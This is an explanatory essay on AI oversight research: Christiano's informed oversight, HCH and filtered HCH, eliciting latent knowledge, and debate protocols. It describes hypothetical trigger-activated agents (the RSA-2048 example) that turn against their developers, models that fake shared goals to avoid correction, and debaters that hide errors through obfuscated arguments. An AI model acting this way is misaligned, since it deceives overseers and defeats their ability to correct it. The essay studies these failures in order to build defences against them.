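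For the same reason, Shimi overstates Hubinger's reply when he paraphrases it as meaning that no research we did would convince us of the risk. An engineer might take the computer apart and find a backdoor that neither the overseer nor the agent knew about. This discovery would change the manager's mind without showing that dominance had failed. The backdoor would be an accident rather than a deception, since the agent can't deliberately use a backdoor it doesn't know about.

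Hubinger's reply therefore covers a manager who hasn't examined the agent's beliefs, but not one who examines them and draws the wrong conclusion. More information about those beliefs helps her only if she can judge well when to trust them. Christiano's case is strongest when developers can make that judgment and weakest when the agent reasons in ways that nobody knows how to assess, which may be true of the agents that people most need to oversee.

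### Arguments that convince for bad reasons

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a related problem with procedures that search for the most convincing argument, as an ideal debate would. Such an argument may persuade people for reasons unrelated to the truth. Shah says Christiano's definition doesn't exclude this, because it requires only that we trust the overseer's beliefs above our own and the agent's. A persuasive but invalid argument might lead us to do so.

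Whether such an argument passes the test depends on how misleading the manager expects it to be. Suppose that after hearing the best available argument for each of 100 designs, the overseer is 90% confident that each one is safe, but only 40 of them are. If the manager knows how misleading the arguments are, she expects 40 safe designs, and the overseer fails the test. If she thinks that people usually find an argument convincing because it is right, she expects 90, and the overseer passes. Dominance therefore protects the manager only from the kinds of bad argument that she would recognise as a problem. It doesn't protect her if the same kinds would mislead both her and the overseer, which is likely if they are both human or are the same person.

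Shah thinks, though he isn't sure, that Christiano hopes to deal with this in two ways. One is to limit what each person in the procedure can see. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano expects that giving a person arbitrarily complicated inputs would lead to bad behaviour. He would restrict her to a set of inputs small enough that she behaves reasonably on all of them, but rich enough that the whole procedure remains universal. For example, she might see only short questions and short answers, so that no one could persuade her with a moving 50-page essay.

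This makes persuasion harder, but it can also keep people from using what they know. An engineer may recognise a dangerous design only when she sees the whole diagram, so she can't use that skill if she sees one component at a time. Because the overseer must know everything the manager knows, an overseer made up of such restricted people may fail to dominate the agent from the manager's viewpoint. Christiano could then show only that the overseer dominates the agent from a less informed viewpoint, which may not be trustworthy. He also thinks a large team could still behave badly on some unusual questions, even if each member sees only ordinary ones.

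The other defence is to check the reasoning before using the answer. More copies of the procedure look for the best argument that something in the reasoning has gone wrong, and if they judge the argument to be good, they withhold the answer. Running the check three times and taking a majority vote makes a mistake less likely. If each check misses a problem 1 time in 1,000, and the checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three miss it is about 3 in a million.

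The assumption that checkers err independently is hard to justify. A misleading argument that works on one human checker will probably work on two more who reason the same way. If all three always make the same mistake, the risk stays at 1 in 1,000. The risk could be far higher for an argument that the search selected because it persuades people like them. Shah likewise considers inputs that are very likely to cause failure to be the harder case, and says he doesn't understand how the proposal would handle them.

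### The agent that waits for a signal

Even a perfect overseer leaves the problem of changed situations. Christiano's example, which he calls simple but silly, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, though anyone who had them could check them in an instant by multiplying. Suppose an agent works as follows:

- It checks whether its input contains the two primes.
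- If it doesn't find them, it does the best work it can.
- If it finds them, it turns against its developers.

The primes never appear during training. If the agent trains on 10 million cases, it does good work on all of them and gets the same reward as a trustworthy agent would, so the rewards don't lead training to favor either agent. Years later somebody factors the number and publishes the result, and the agent reads it.

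As Shah explains, universality doesn't solve this, because it means only that the overseer knows what the agent knows now. While the agent is writing an ordinary piece of code, it can't really be said to "know" that it will betray anyone. It has checked for two numbers, not found them, and carried on, so the harmful part of the program hasn't run. The fix for the lookup table, which is to require the overseer to dominate the whole training process, doesn't obviously help either, because the harmful part never ran during training.

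An agent could also wait deliberately. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a model that learns what its developers are rewarding and acts as if it shares their goals, so that training doesn't change its real goals. Such an agent has a plan, and an overseer who dominated its beliefs should know about it. The RSA-2048 agent needs only a rule about what to do if a certain input arrives.

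Someone who read the agent's program could still ascribe to it the belief "I will attack when I see the primes", and a broad enough version of Christiano's condition would then require the overseer to know this. But knowing it wouldn't be enough to correct the agent. In the derivation, the overseer rewards an action according to its value, and the code the agent writes today is as good as it looks. If the code is worth 10, an honest overseer gives it a reward of 10, even if she is certain that the agent will betray her in five years. To discourage the betrayal, she must also penalise the agent for what it would do in situations that haven't arisen.

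Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish between low-stakes settings, in which no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, and high-stakes settings, in which the worst cases matter. Even if an agent's choices fall short of the best available by an average of only 0.01 points over a million cases, the whole shortfall could come from ten cases in which it loses 1,000 points each. Christiano considers the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with present-day methods might prove impossible.

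### Describing situations instead of constructing them

*Adversarial training* is a natural remedy for high-stakes settings. A second system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the agent behave unacceptably, and developers then train the agent to behave well on them. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether this could make a system that continues stories reliable enough. If the adversary found every bad input and training corrected the agent's behaviour on all of them, the agent would be safe in any situation.

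But to construct a bad input for the RSA-2048 agent, the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048. Guessing is hopeless, since a randomly chosen prime of the right size has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being one of the two factors. Estimating how often the agent misbehaves on a large sample of artificial inputs also fails, because such inputs are so rare that even a perfect estimate would be too close to zero to affect training.

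Christiano's proposal is to let the adversary describe an input without producing it. Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*, and here it could be "the agent sees the prime factors of RSA-2048". Let *B* be 1 if the agent behaves unacceptably and 0 if it doesn't. Instead of looking for a particular input for which *B* = 1, the adversary looks for a description *D* that makes

𝔼¹[*B* | the input fits *D*]

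high, where the estimate is the overseer's. For the RSA-2048 agent it is close to 1. The overseer can penalise the agent for this even though nobody can write down an input that fits the description.

To make such an estimate, the overseer or the adversary must understand something about how the agent works. Suppose the agent has an internal switch that is off until the multiplication gives the right answer. An adversary with good tools for examining the agent could turn the switch on by hand, see what the rest of the program does, and find the attack without knowing the primes. In a real neural network, the equivalent of the switch might be spread over millions of numbers, which would make it much harder to find.

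The adversary's choice of descriptions must be restricted. Shah gives the example of a world in which the agent kills all humans. No agent can behave acceptably in an input that fits this description, because the description already includes the bad behaviour, so penalising agents for it would penalise safe and dangerous agents alike. Developers would need a rule that lets the adversary describe every danger that could really arise but excludes descriptions that make good behaviour impossible or unreasonably difficult. *D* may also describe something that can never happen. Forcing an agent's switches into a strange combination might produce bad behaviour that no real input would cause, and training against that behaviour could waste effort and make the agent worse at its job.

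Developers who use this supplement still need informed oversight. Christiano thinks they need to know what the agent knows both to reward its ordinary work correctly and to recognise unacceptable behaviour when the adversary finds it. Even if the adversary finds an input, such as the factors of RSA-2048, that leads the agent to submit a computer design with a hidden backdoor, an uninformed overseer will still approve the design.

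The idea of describing situations convinced Shah that the adversary's task could be manageable, which made him considerably more optimistic about the approach. He also points out that people wouldn't have to understand the agent themselves, because the tools for examining it are there to help the overseer and the adversary, whose abilities can grow along with the agent's. He still thinks a guarantee would be hard to get, since adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability. He hopes that situations in which an agent is deliberately working against people form a natural enough category for the adversary to find them without examining countless individual inputs. Experiments could provide evidence on this, but even if the method worked in every case researchers tried, there might be another signal none of them had thought to describe.

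## Whether amplification can produce such an overseer

The safety argument requires an overseer who dominates the agent. Christiano hopes to get one from HCH, a tree of people who consult copies of themselves, or from a system trained to approximate HCH.

However capable we make an overseer, some computation will be beyond her. Suppose she can carry out a million steps, and a program applies a scrambling function to a starting number a billion times, then prints whether the result is odd or even. If nobody knows a shortcut, the overseer can only put the chance of "even" at 0.5. But the manager knows what the program does, so when she learns that it printed "even", she is almost certain that this is correct. Giving the overseer a trillion steps would solve this case, but somebody could then write a program that scrambles the number a quadrillion times.

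This is why *Towards formalizing universality* matches each computation *C* with its own overseer, *A*[*C*], whose resources grow with *C*. Christiano models an overseer only slightly more powerful than *C* on the universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown.

In the comments on the post, he gives a more precise target. He hopes that, for some constant *k* greater than 1, a tree allowed *kn* consultations dominates any tree allowed *n*. If *k* is 3, a tree allowed 3,000 consultations would dominate every tree limited to 1,000, but it would not have to dominate one allowed 2,500.

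### With and without perfect optimisation

In the ideal version of the proposal, *A*[*C*] depends only on how complex *C* is, so any two equally complex programs get the same overseer. The people in the tree also have a perfect optimiser, which finds the best of any set of options without using any computation. If they need the password to a file, the optimiser supplies one that works, so they only have to test that one. Christiano calls this version *max-HCH*.

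He also describes a version that uses the optimiser only to find advice. One part of the procedure rates how informative a piece of advice would be for a given question. The optimiser picks the highest-rated piece from all those about as long as the description of *C*, and another part of the procedure uses that advice to answer the question. If the question is whether the login code is secure, the chosen advice might be "check whether the library clears its memory".

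Rohin Shah explains why perfect optimisation greatly reduces the computation an overseer needs. Suppose 1,000 programs analyse the login code in different ways, and only one finds the library's fault. An overseer who had to repeat all their work would need about 1,000 times the resources of any one of them. With a perfect optimiser, she can examine only the program whose findings matter most, which takes about as much computation as that program used. She must still express its findings in plain English, and Shah isn't sure she always can.

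Nobody has a perfect optimiser, so in the practical version *A*[*C*] uses *C* itself as a hint. If *C* trains a neural network, the developers could train the overseer's assistants jointly with that network, and the people in the tree could look up individual training examples. They could also use *interpretability* tools, which examine a network's internal activity for information about what it is computing. Debate, an alternative construction, also has an ideal and a practical version.

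Christiano's arguments are mostly about the ideal case, because he doesn't expect a practical version to be universal unless the ideal version is. Even if HCH is universal with perfect optimisation, he thinks the practical designs he lists would need further ideas to work.

### Programs that deduce or simulate

Christiano considers several kinds of program that an overseer might find hard to dominate. In the first three cases, *C* finds a program *f* that correctly answers a set of historical questions, as in the search for a photo-labeling program, then uses *f* to answer new ones. The overseer must therefore know whatever *f*'s reasoning implies.

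The easiest case is a program that makes deductions. Suppose *f* predicts whether Bob is bluffing at poker. It starts from the rules of the game and from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The people in the tree can make the same deductions for each recorded hand and compare the results with what happened. If the axioms give each of 20 outcomes a probability of 0.9, and the best alternative gives each a probability of 0.5, the record favours the axioms by

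(0.9 ÷ 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 127,000 to 1.

Someone who had given the axioms a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true should now be about 99% sure of them. The tree can then apply them to new hands and reach the same conclusions as *f*. The work is easy to divide, since each person can check one hand. But the tree needs access to both the training data and the axioms. A perfect optimiser could find the axioms, but a practical overseer would have to extract them from *f*.

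Next, suppose *f* answers questions by simulating physical events. The tree can test the simulation against the historical record in the same way. But if *f* is the atom-by-atom simulation of Alice and Bob's room, the tree may establish that the simulation is accurate and still be unable to tell that Alice is angry. For that it needs what Christiano calls a *bridging hypothesis*, a claim about how low-level facts correspond to everyday ones. For example, the hypothesis might be that one group of atoms is Alice and that a certain pattern in it means anger. If this is right, the pattern should tend to appear just before she raises her voice, which the tree can check.

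Christiano hopes that finding the bridging hypothesis isn't much harder than finding *f*. The search chose *f* because it correctly answered historical questions about everyday facts, so *f* must already contain part of the correspondence between atoms and those facts. This argument is weaker for facts that the questions didn't cover. For example, if the questions were all about what people said, *f* had to map atoms to speech but not necessarily to moods.

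### A program that reasons in an unfamiliar way

Christiano's third case is a program, *f*, that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a matrix, or table of numbers. Each row and its matching column stand for a statement, and the entry where two statements meet represents the probability that both are true. *f* starts without these probabilities, but it has some rules they must obey. For example, if statements A and B together imply C, the probability that A and B are both true can't exceed the probability that A and C are both true. Of all the tables that satisfy the rules, *f* picks the one with the largest *determinant*, a single number calculated from all the entries. It then reads off the entry for "the market will rise".

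Suppose the table has one row for something certain and one for "the market will rise", which has probability *p*. The determinant is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5. Now add a row for "interest rates will fall", with probability *q*, and suppose the market can rise only if rates fall. The determinant becomes

*p*(*q* − *p*)(1 − *q*),

which is largest when *p* = 1/3 and *q* = 2/3. The forecast for the market drops from 50% to about 33%, and the table now also contains a belief about interest rates.

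With a table of 10,000 unlabelled rows, the tree could easily learn that *f* predicts the market well, but it would be much harder to learn that row 6,203 is about interest rates and that its entries are worth trusting. There is a mathematical argument for why such tables tend to be accurate, but Christiano doesn't think the overseer can count on finding it. The argument may be harder to find than *f*, and much longer. Other methods may work well even if no such argument exists. The overseer therefore has to work out what the rows mean, and whether to believe them, from the program's success.

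He suggests that a careful Bayesian could do this by looking for the explanation with the highest prior probability. One explanation combines two separate claims, that the table obeys the rules that would hold if row 6,203 were about interest rates and that it also happens to predict the market. Another explains both facts with a single claim, that the world tends to be as the largest-determinant table describes it, with row 6,203 standing for interest rates. If the two separate claims are independent and each has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, together they have a probability of 1 in a million. If the single claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and explains the evidence equally well, it is 100 times as probable. A tree that accepts the single claim should also accept what the table implies about interest rates.

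Nothing guarantees that the priors will be this way. Christiano hopes that the single explanation will be more probable exactly when people would, on reflection, trust the table. He calls the discussion speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies here.

### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

Some methods deserve trust before they have a track record, such as the program that prints only theorems whose proofs have been checked. Similarly, a program *f* might design a new reasoner *g* and have good reason to expect *g* to work. The manager then trusts *g* because she trusts *f*'s judgment.

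Christiano's strategy is for the overseer to dominate *f* first, so that she knows why *f* expects *g* to work. She can then try to dominate *g*, starting with everything she and *f* knew. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case, and much more worried about opaque programs that "just work".

The strategy requires every step to succeed. If *g* designs another reasoner, which designs another, and so on, and the overseer has an independent 1% chance of missing something important at each stage, she has only about a 61% chance of getting through 50 stages without a mistake.

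### Ramanujan's intuition

People in HCH have to communicate their reasoning in words, and some reasoning may be lost this way. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu cites a problem given to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. On a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The problem was to find *n* and the number of that house, given that *n* is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of problems. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction and asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind".

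An answer to this puzzle is easy to check. If there are 288 houses and the house is number 204, the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning in words can verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have verified most of them this way. He doubts that such reasoning can reproduce the intuitions behind the results, so he is sceptical that HCH could dominate an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. He adds that he may be wrong to think HCH would have to reproduce those intuitions.

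Christiano replied that a universal overseer may use an intuition simply because it works. Suppose the prover has announced 1,000 theorems and people have since proved them all. Someone in the tree can ask whether the prover has been right in the past, and if it has, the overseer can trust its next theorem. The overseer needs more than this record only if the same intuitions also suggest facts that the record doesn't support.

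For example, the prover may make claims that nobody can check. "The prover is always right" and "the prover is right whenever people can check" both predict the 1,000 successes, so if the first was 20 times as probable as the second beforehand, it still is. Wei Dai, a critic of the proposal, worried that the second might end up almost 50% likely, which would be unsafe in a procedure that relies on many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also thought the second possibility probably wouldn't be catastrophic unless the prover was trying to cause harm. If it was telling the truth only to earn people's trust and exploit it later, its record wouldn't reveal this, and the overseer would have to know what was going on inside it.

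### What it costs to understand the agent

Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover, find out why it works and reason in the same way. He saw no reason to expect this to take only a constant multiple of the work of running the prover. The overseer might first need a good theory of *logical uncertainty*, meaning how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. If the work needed to understand a program grew as the square of its budget, understanding a program with a budget of 1,000 would take a million units, but a *k* of 3 allows only 3,000. Raising *k* to 1,000 would be enough for that program but not for one with a budget of 2,000.

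He also worried that the result could not compete with ordinary machine learning. If the overseer understands everything the agent is doing, and training changes the agent a little at a time to suit her, then she is in effect programming it by hand. Writing the program directly would probably be quicker, and people use machine learning because it can produce systems they don't know how to write.

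Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know what facts the agent "knows", but doesn't need to fully understand what the agent does. His example is *linear regression*, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. A computer can find the weights for 50 variables far more easily than a person could choose them, but Christiano thinks the finished model probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks. The example weakens the comparison with programming by hand, but it doesn't show that an overseer can discover, within a budget of *kn*, what a more sophisticated agent "knows".

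An overseer who isn't well informed enough has two options. She can reward only the actions whose benefits she can foresee, but then the agent has no incentive to use knowledge she lacks. Or she can also reward actions because similar ones have turned out well before. Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out, but it could lead her to reward the network agent for silencing the alarms.

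Running the overseer also takes computation. Suppose each action an agent takes during training requires one unit of computation, and the overseer needs 10 units to evaluate it. Evaluating every action would multiply the computation needed for training by 11. Evaluating one in ten would double it, and evaluating one in a hundred would add only 10%. Christiano proposes having the overseer evaluate less than a tenth of the actions, using *semi-supervised* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from many actions but receives a reward for only some of them. Whether this can compete with ordinary reinforcement learning is an empirical question.

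If it can't, he thinks a tenfold slowdown might still be less of a handicap than giving up reinforcement learning. But he has written that a project ten times slower than its rivals would be "almost totally doomed", so the proposal depends heavily on keeping evaluations rare.

Even with fewer evaluations, a sophisticated overseer may limit how many actions the agent can consider. An agent searching for highly rewarded actions must itself estimate how the overseer will judge each one. With 1,000 units of computation per decision, it can consider 1,000 actions if estimating a simple reward takes 1 unit, but only 100 if estimating a sophisticated overseer's reaction takes 10.

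### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more basic objection in 2018. He didn't see how a large number of people with limited understanding could form a system that understands much more, unless they were carrying out an algorithm none of them understood. Their good intentions wouldn't make such an algorithm safe, because they could follow its instructions honestly and still cause harm. Even if they were free to refuse an instruction, they couldn't tell which ones to refuse.

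Yudkowsky asked Christiano how a series of agents could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how quickly slopes change, if each agent started the day knowing arithmetic, could learn algebra by the evening, and then stopped running. He chose this example because he thought nobody could explain the method well enough for engineering work to someone who didn't understand calculus. Each agent could leave notes for the next, but the next would have only a day to make sense of them.

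Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful computation, and said his argument didn't assume that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thought particular optimisation pressures make systems misaligned. He wanted to start with weak agents that aren't under such pressures, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing those pressures, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and proposed settling this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

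Yudkowsky also pointed out that you can test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes by giving it some cubes, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. Agents that were perfect copies of people would have no hidden aims that those people lacked, but he and Christiano both thought perfect imitation was unrealistic. Christiano proposed a smarter overseer who could see enough of the agent's thinking to notice the signals, along with methods for finding situations in which the agent would behave badly. He wrote that if either informed oversight or reliable behaviour in the worst case proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

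Amplification raises the overseer's ability in stages, so she doesn't have to be smarter than every possible AI. At each stage, developers use their most capable aligned system to oversee one that is only a little more capable. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the first amplification experiments, guessed that Yudkowsky would see an aligned system with an IQ of 199 as very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but would doubt that developers will have the 199 system. On this view, even if the gap is small at every later stage, the first stage could fail, because producing even a weak aligned system may require a learning algorithm so powerful that it could develop dangerous aims of its own.

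### Using HCH to check itself

A tree of well-meaning people could develop harmful computations too. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores her question and replies, "The person at the top urgently needs to know this", followed by a gripping argument. The person above her is convinced and passes it on. If one in every 10,000 replies were like this, the 59,049 people at the bottom of a tree would produce about six such messages, and the most persuasive would be passed furthest up the tree, whether or not they were true. Christiano considers trees of as many as 10¹⁰⁰ people, in which this kind of selection could be far more powerful than the evolution that produced humans.

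His proposed safeguard is *filtered HCH*, the defence already mentioned, in which a majority of three checks decides whether to withhold an answer. Each check examines a transcript of all the subquestions and replies behind the answer, and treats the replies as untrusted evidence, whereas the original tree relies on them. Filtered HCH also applies the same procedure to its own work. The hope is that any computation trying to subvert the tree must contain the knowledge of why its attempt could succeed. If filtered HCH dominates all the computations that a smaller tree could contain, it will have this knowledge too and withhold the answer.

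The checkers need a larger budget than the tree they check, which gives them more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose a tree with budget *n* has a 0.001 chance of turning harmful, a checker needs *k* = 3 times that budget, and the risk grows in proportion. Each checker then has a 0.003 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

3 × 0.003² × 0.997 + 0.003³ ≈ 0.000027,

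which is about 37 times lower than the original risk. But if *k* is 20, each checker fails with probability 0.02 and the majority fails with probability about 0.0012, which is slightly worse than the original 0.001. So if the cost of understanding a computation grows faster than the computation itself, as Wei Dai feared, filtering may stop helping as the trees get larger.

A reply to Zhu's post suggests that the filter could reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. This would limit the resources the filter uses, but it might reject all work like Ramanujan's.

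The figure of 0.000027 also assumes that the checkers fail independently. If a tenth of each checker's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance that the majority fails rises to about 0.00032, which is 12 times higher. If some argument fools each checker with probability 0.9, it will fool the majority about 97% of the time, so three checkers do worse than one on that argument.

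### Eliciting latent knowledge

In practice, an overseer has to extract what the agent knows from a trained neural network. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 report with the camera-tampering example, poses a specific version of this problem. Developers want to train a *reporter* that uses the internal activity of the system's prediction model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

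People can train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer. Training might produce a reporter that translates what the model knows into ordinary language, or one that predicts what a person looking at the camera pictures would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter would answer that the diamond is gone, and the second would answer that it is safe. But both get the same score in training if the people who wrote the training answers were always right.

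Christiano and his co-authors called the second reporter a *human simulator*. The evaluation simulator in Friedl and colleagues' 2026 impossibility theorem generalises the human simulator by letting the evaluator be any mechanism, including an amplified overseer. Their paper defines a fact as *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly. Developers can't base a reward directly on a fact that is latent for them, but they can base it on their best guess about that fact.

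Giving people all the agent's data may not be enough for them to oversee it. In one of the paper's examples, a drone navigates using laser measurements. Its operator receives the same measurements but can't interpret them, so the drone may know the shapes of nearby objects much better than she does. If she rewards the drone's answers about those shapes, she is rewarding it for agreeing with her guesses.

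The paper also shows that, in suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to work out the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty, as long as the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

The impossibility theorem also would not apply to a sufficiently well-informed overseer, because it requires that the evaluator be wrong in some situation. If an amplified overseer always knew what the agent knew, it wouldn't matter whether the agent reported its own beliefs or predicted the overseer's. But a practical overseer would need something like the honest reporter to learn what the agent knows. Christiano suggests joint training and interpretability as ways around this circularity, and the theorem doesn't rule them out.

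To test such methods, researchers need models whose beliefs they already know. This is hard to arrange with existing systems, as Smith and colleagues found with Gemini. Friedl and colleagues recommend building test models with hidden knowledge and studying whether honesty on questions that people can check carries over to harder ones.

Their theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. A real network may have nothing that corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault", just as the simulation of Alice's atoms has no variable for her mood. An overseer would then need a bridging hypothesis before she could say what an honest answer was.

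## Debate with a judge weaker than the debaters

An amplified overseer has to find out what the agent knows with help from assistants who may not know it either. In debate, that task falls to a second AI system about as capable as the agent, which wins by exposing the agent's mistakes. The weaker judge only has to judge one small step correctly at the end, but this works only if the honest debater can lead her to a step that reveals the error.

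*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work in code review. A reviewing AI claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coding AI traces through the function and cites the documentation of a library the function uses. The reviewing AI replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code. In the login example, a debate could have exposed the library's fault in the same way, but only if the opposing AI knew about the fault.

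### Following a claim down to one step

To work out how far a weak judge could reach, Irving and colleagues replaced her with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions she can work out in that time. If Alice can propose a solution, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check. If Bob can then reply, Alice can win on question *q* when

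∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

In words, there is a statement *x* Alice can make such that, for every reply *y* Bob could give, the judge *H* sides with her. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every", so longer debates can resolve harder questions.

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can answer any question in *PSPACE*. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether a player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

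One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half where he thinks her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 |
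| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime and 16 is not |

The judge checks that each split adds up, then checks whether 15 is prime. She never counts the primes. If a total is wrong but its two parts add up to it, at least one part must also be wrong, so Bob always has a false claim to challenge. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits, the debate would take only 1,000 splits.

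The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for a class of problems closely related to PSPACE, the number of places she has to check in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but a real person may not be one. If the judge thought 15 was prime, Alice would win with a false count. Bob also has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰ steps, so no real debater could carry it out. They present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

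### Obfuscated arguments

Bob can lose even when he knows that Alice is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, the product of two unknown primes, is prime. Both debaters know from a fast calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, that it isn't. But Alice divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Only one of these 100 claims is false, and neither debater can tell which one without factoring the number.

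This is an example of the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. In a 100-step argument with one hidden error that neither side can locate, checking one step at random finds the error 1% of the time. Bob would have to check 90 steps to have a 90% chance of finding it. If Alice can defend each step with another 100 steps, he has to guess correctly twice, and his chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Debate needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie, but here Alice can lie with almost no effort and no one can refute her.

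With RSA-2048, Bob could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test instead. In other cases he may have good reason to think there is an error somewhere, but no short argument the judge could follow. She can't let him win just for saying an error exists, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning it, which suggests that debaters could learn it in training.

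### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has 10,000 steps, Bob can check all 10,000, so Alice can't hide an error from him even if she has unlimited computing power.

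This is called *doubly-efficient debate*, because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the computation, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

The debaters must be able to predict what a person would say about any step. People disagree, so one version of the protocol has Alice predict the probability that a person would give a particular answer. For example, she might leave a study out of a review of caffeine and learning, and predict that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks people about that study, and Alice wins if the proportion who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

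This version works only if small changes in people's judgements don't add up to a large change in the result. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows as *K*². With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the judge would need about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A tighter analysis might reduce this number.

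A more basic limitation is that someone must be able to write out the argument. In the code review example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An agent that recognises insecure code from patterns in its training data may have no such argument. The paper leaves open whether an honest debater can have an efficient strategy when no written argument of manageable length exists.

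### Estimating where the error might be

*Prover-estimator debate*, from the 2025 paper, lets Bob be unsure where the error is. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely different combinations of them are.
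4. Alice earns a reward if the new probabilities show that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses the same amount if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

If Bob gives a claim a 90% chance and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 40%, Alice earns 0.5, before any weighting for the round, for having said 90% was too high.

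Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Bob can be certain that her conclusion is false and still give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

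But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can deny the conclusion while giving each subclaim only a 1% chance of being false, so Alice has no large error to expose. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most *ε*, his probability for the conclusion can be off by at most *ρε*, where *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. The 100-step argument has *ρ* = 100.

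Suppose instead that Alice claims more than half of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. Bob would have to overturn 15 of those 60 to change the conclusion, so *ρ* = 60/15 = 4. To deny the conclusion completely, he would have to give at least one sound study a 25% chance of being wrong, which Alice could challenge.

If the debate has *d* levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

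1/*ρ*^(*d*+1)

on nearly every question, however capable Bob is. For any strategy that Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

Pr[Alice is right]/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. This second limit doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make the method less useful but doesn't let a dishonest Alice win on average. Three of the authors found an error in the earlier version of the theorem, and the version of July 2026 uses a corrected definition of stability.

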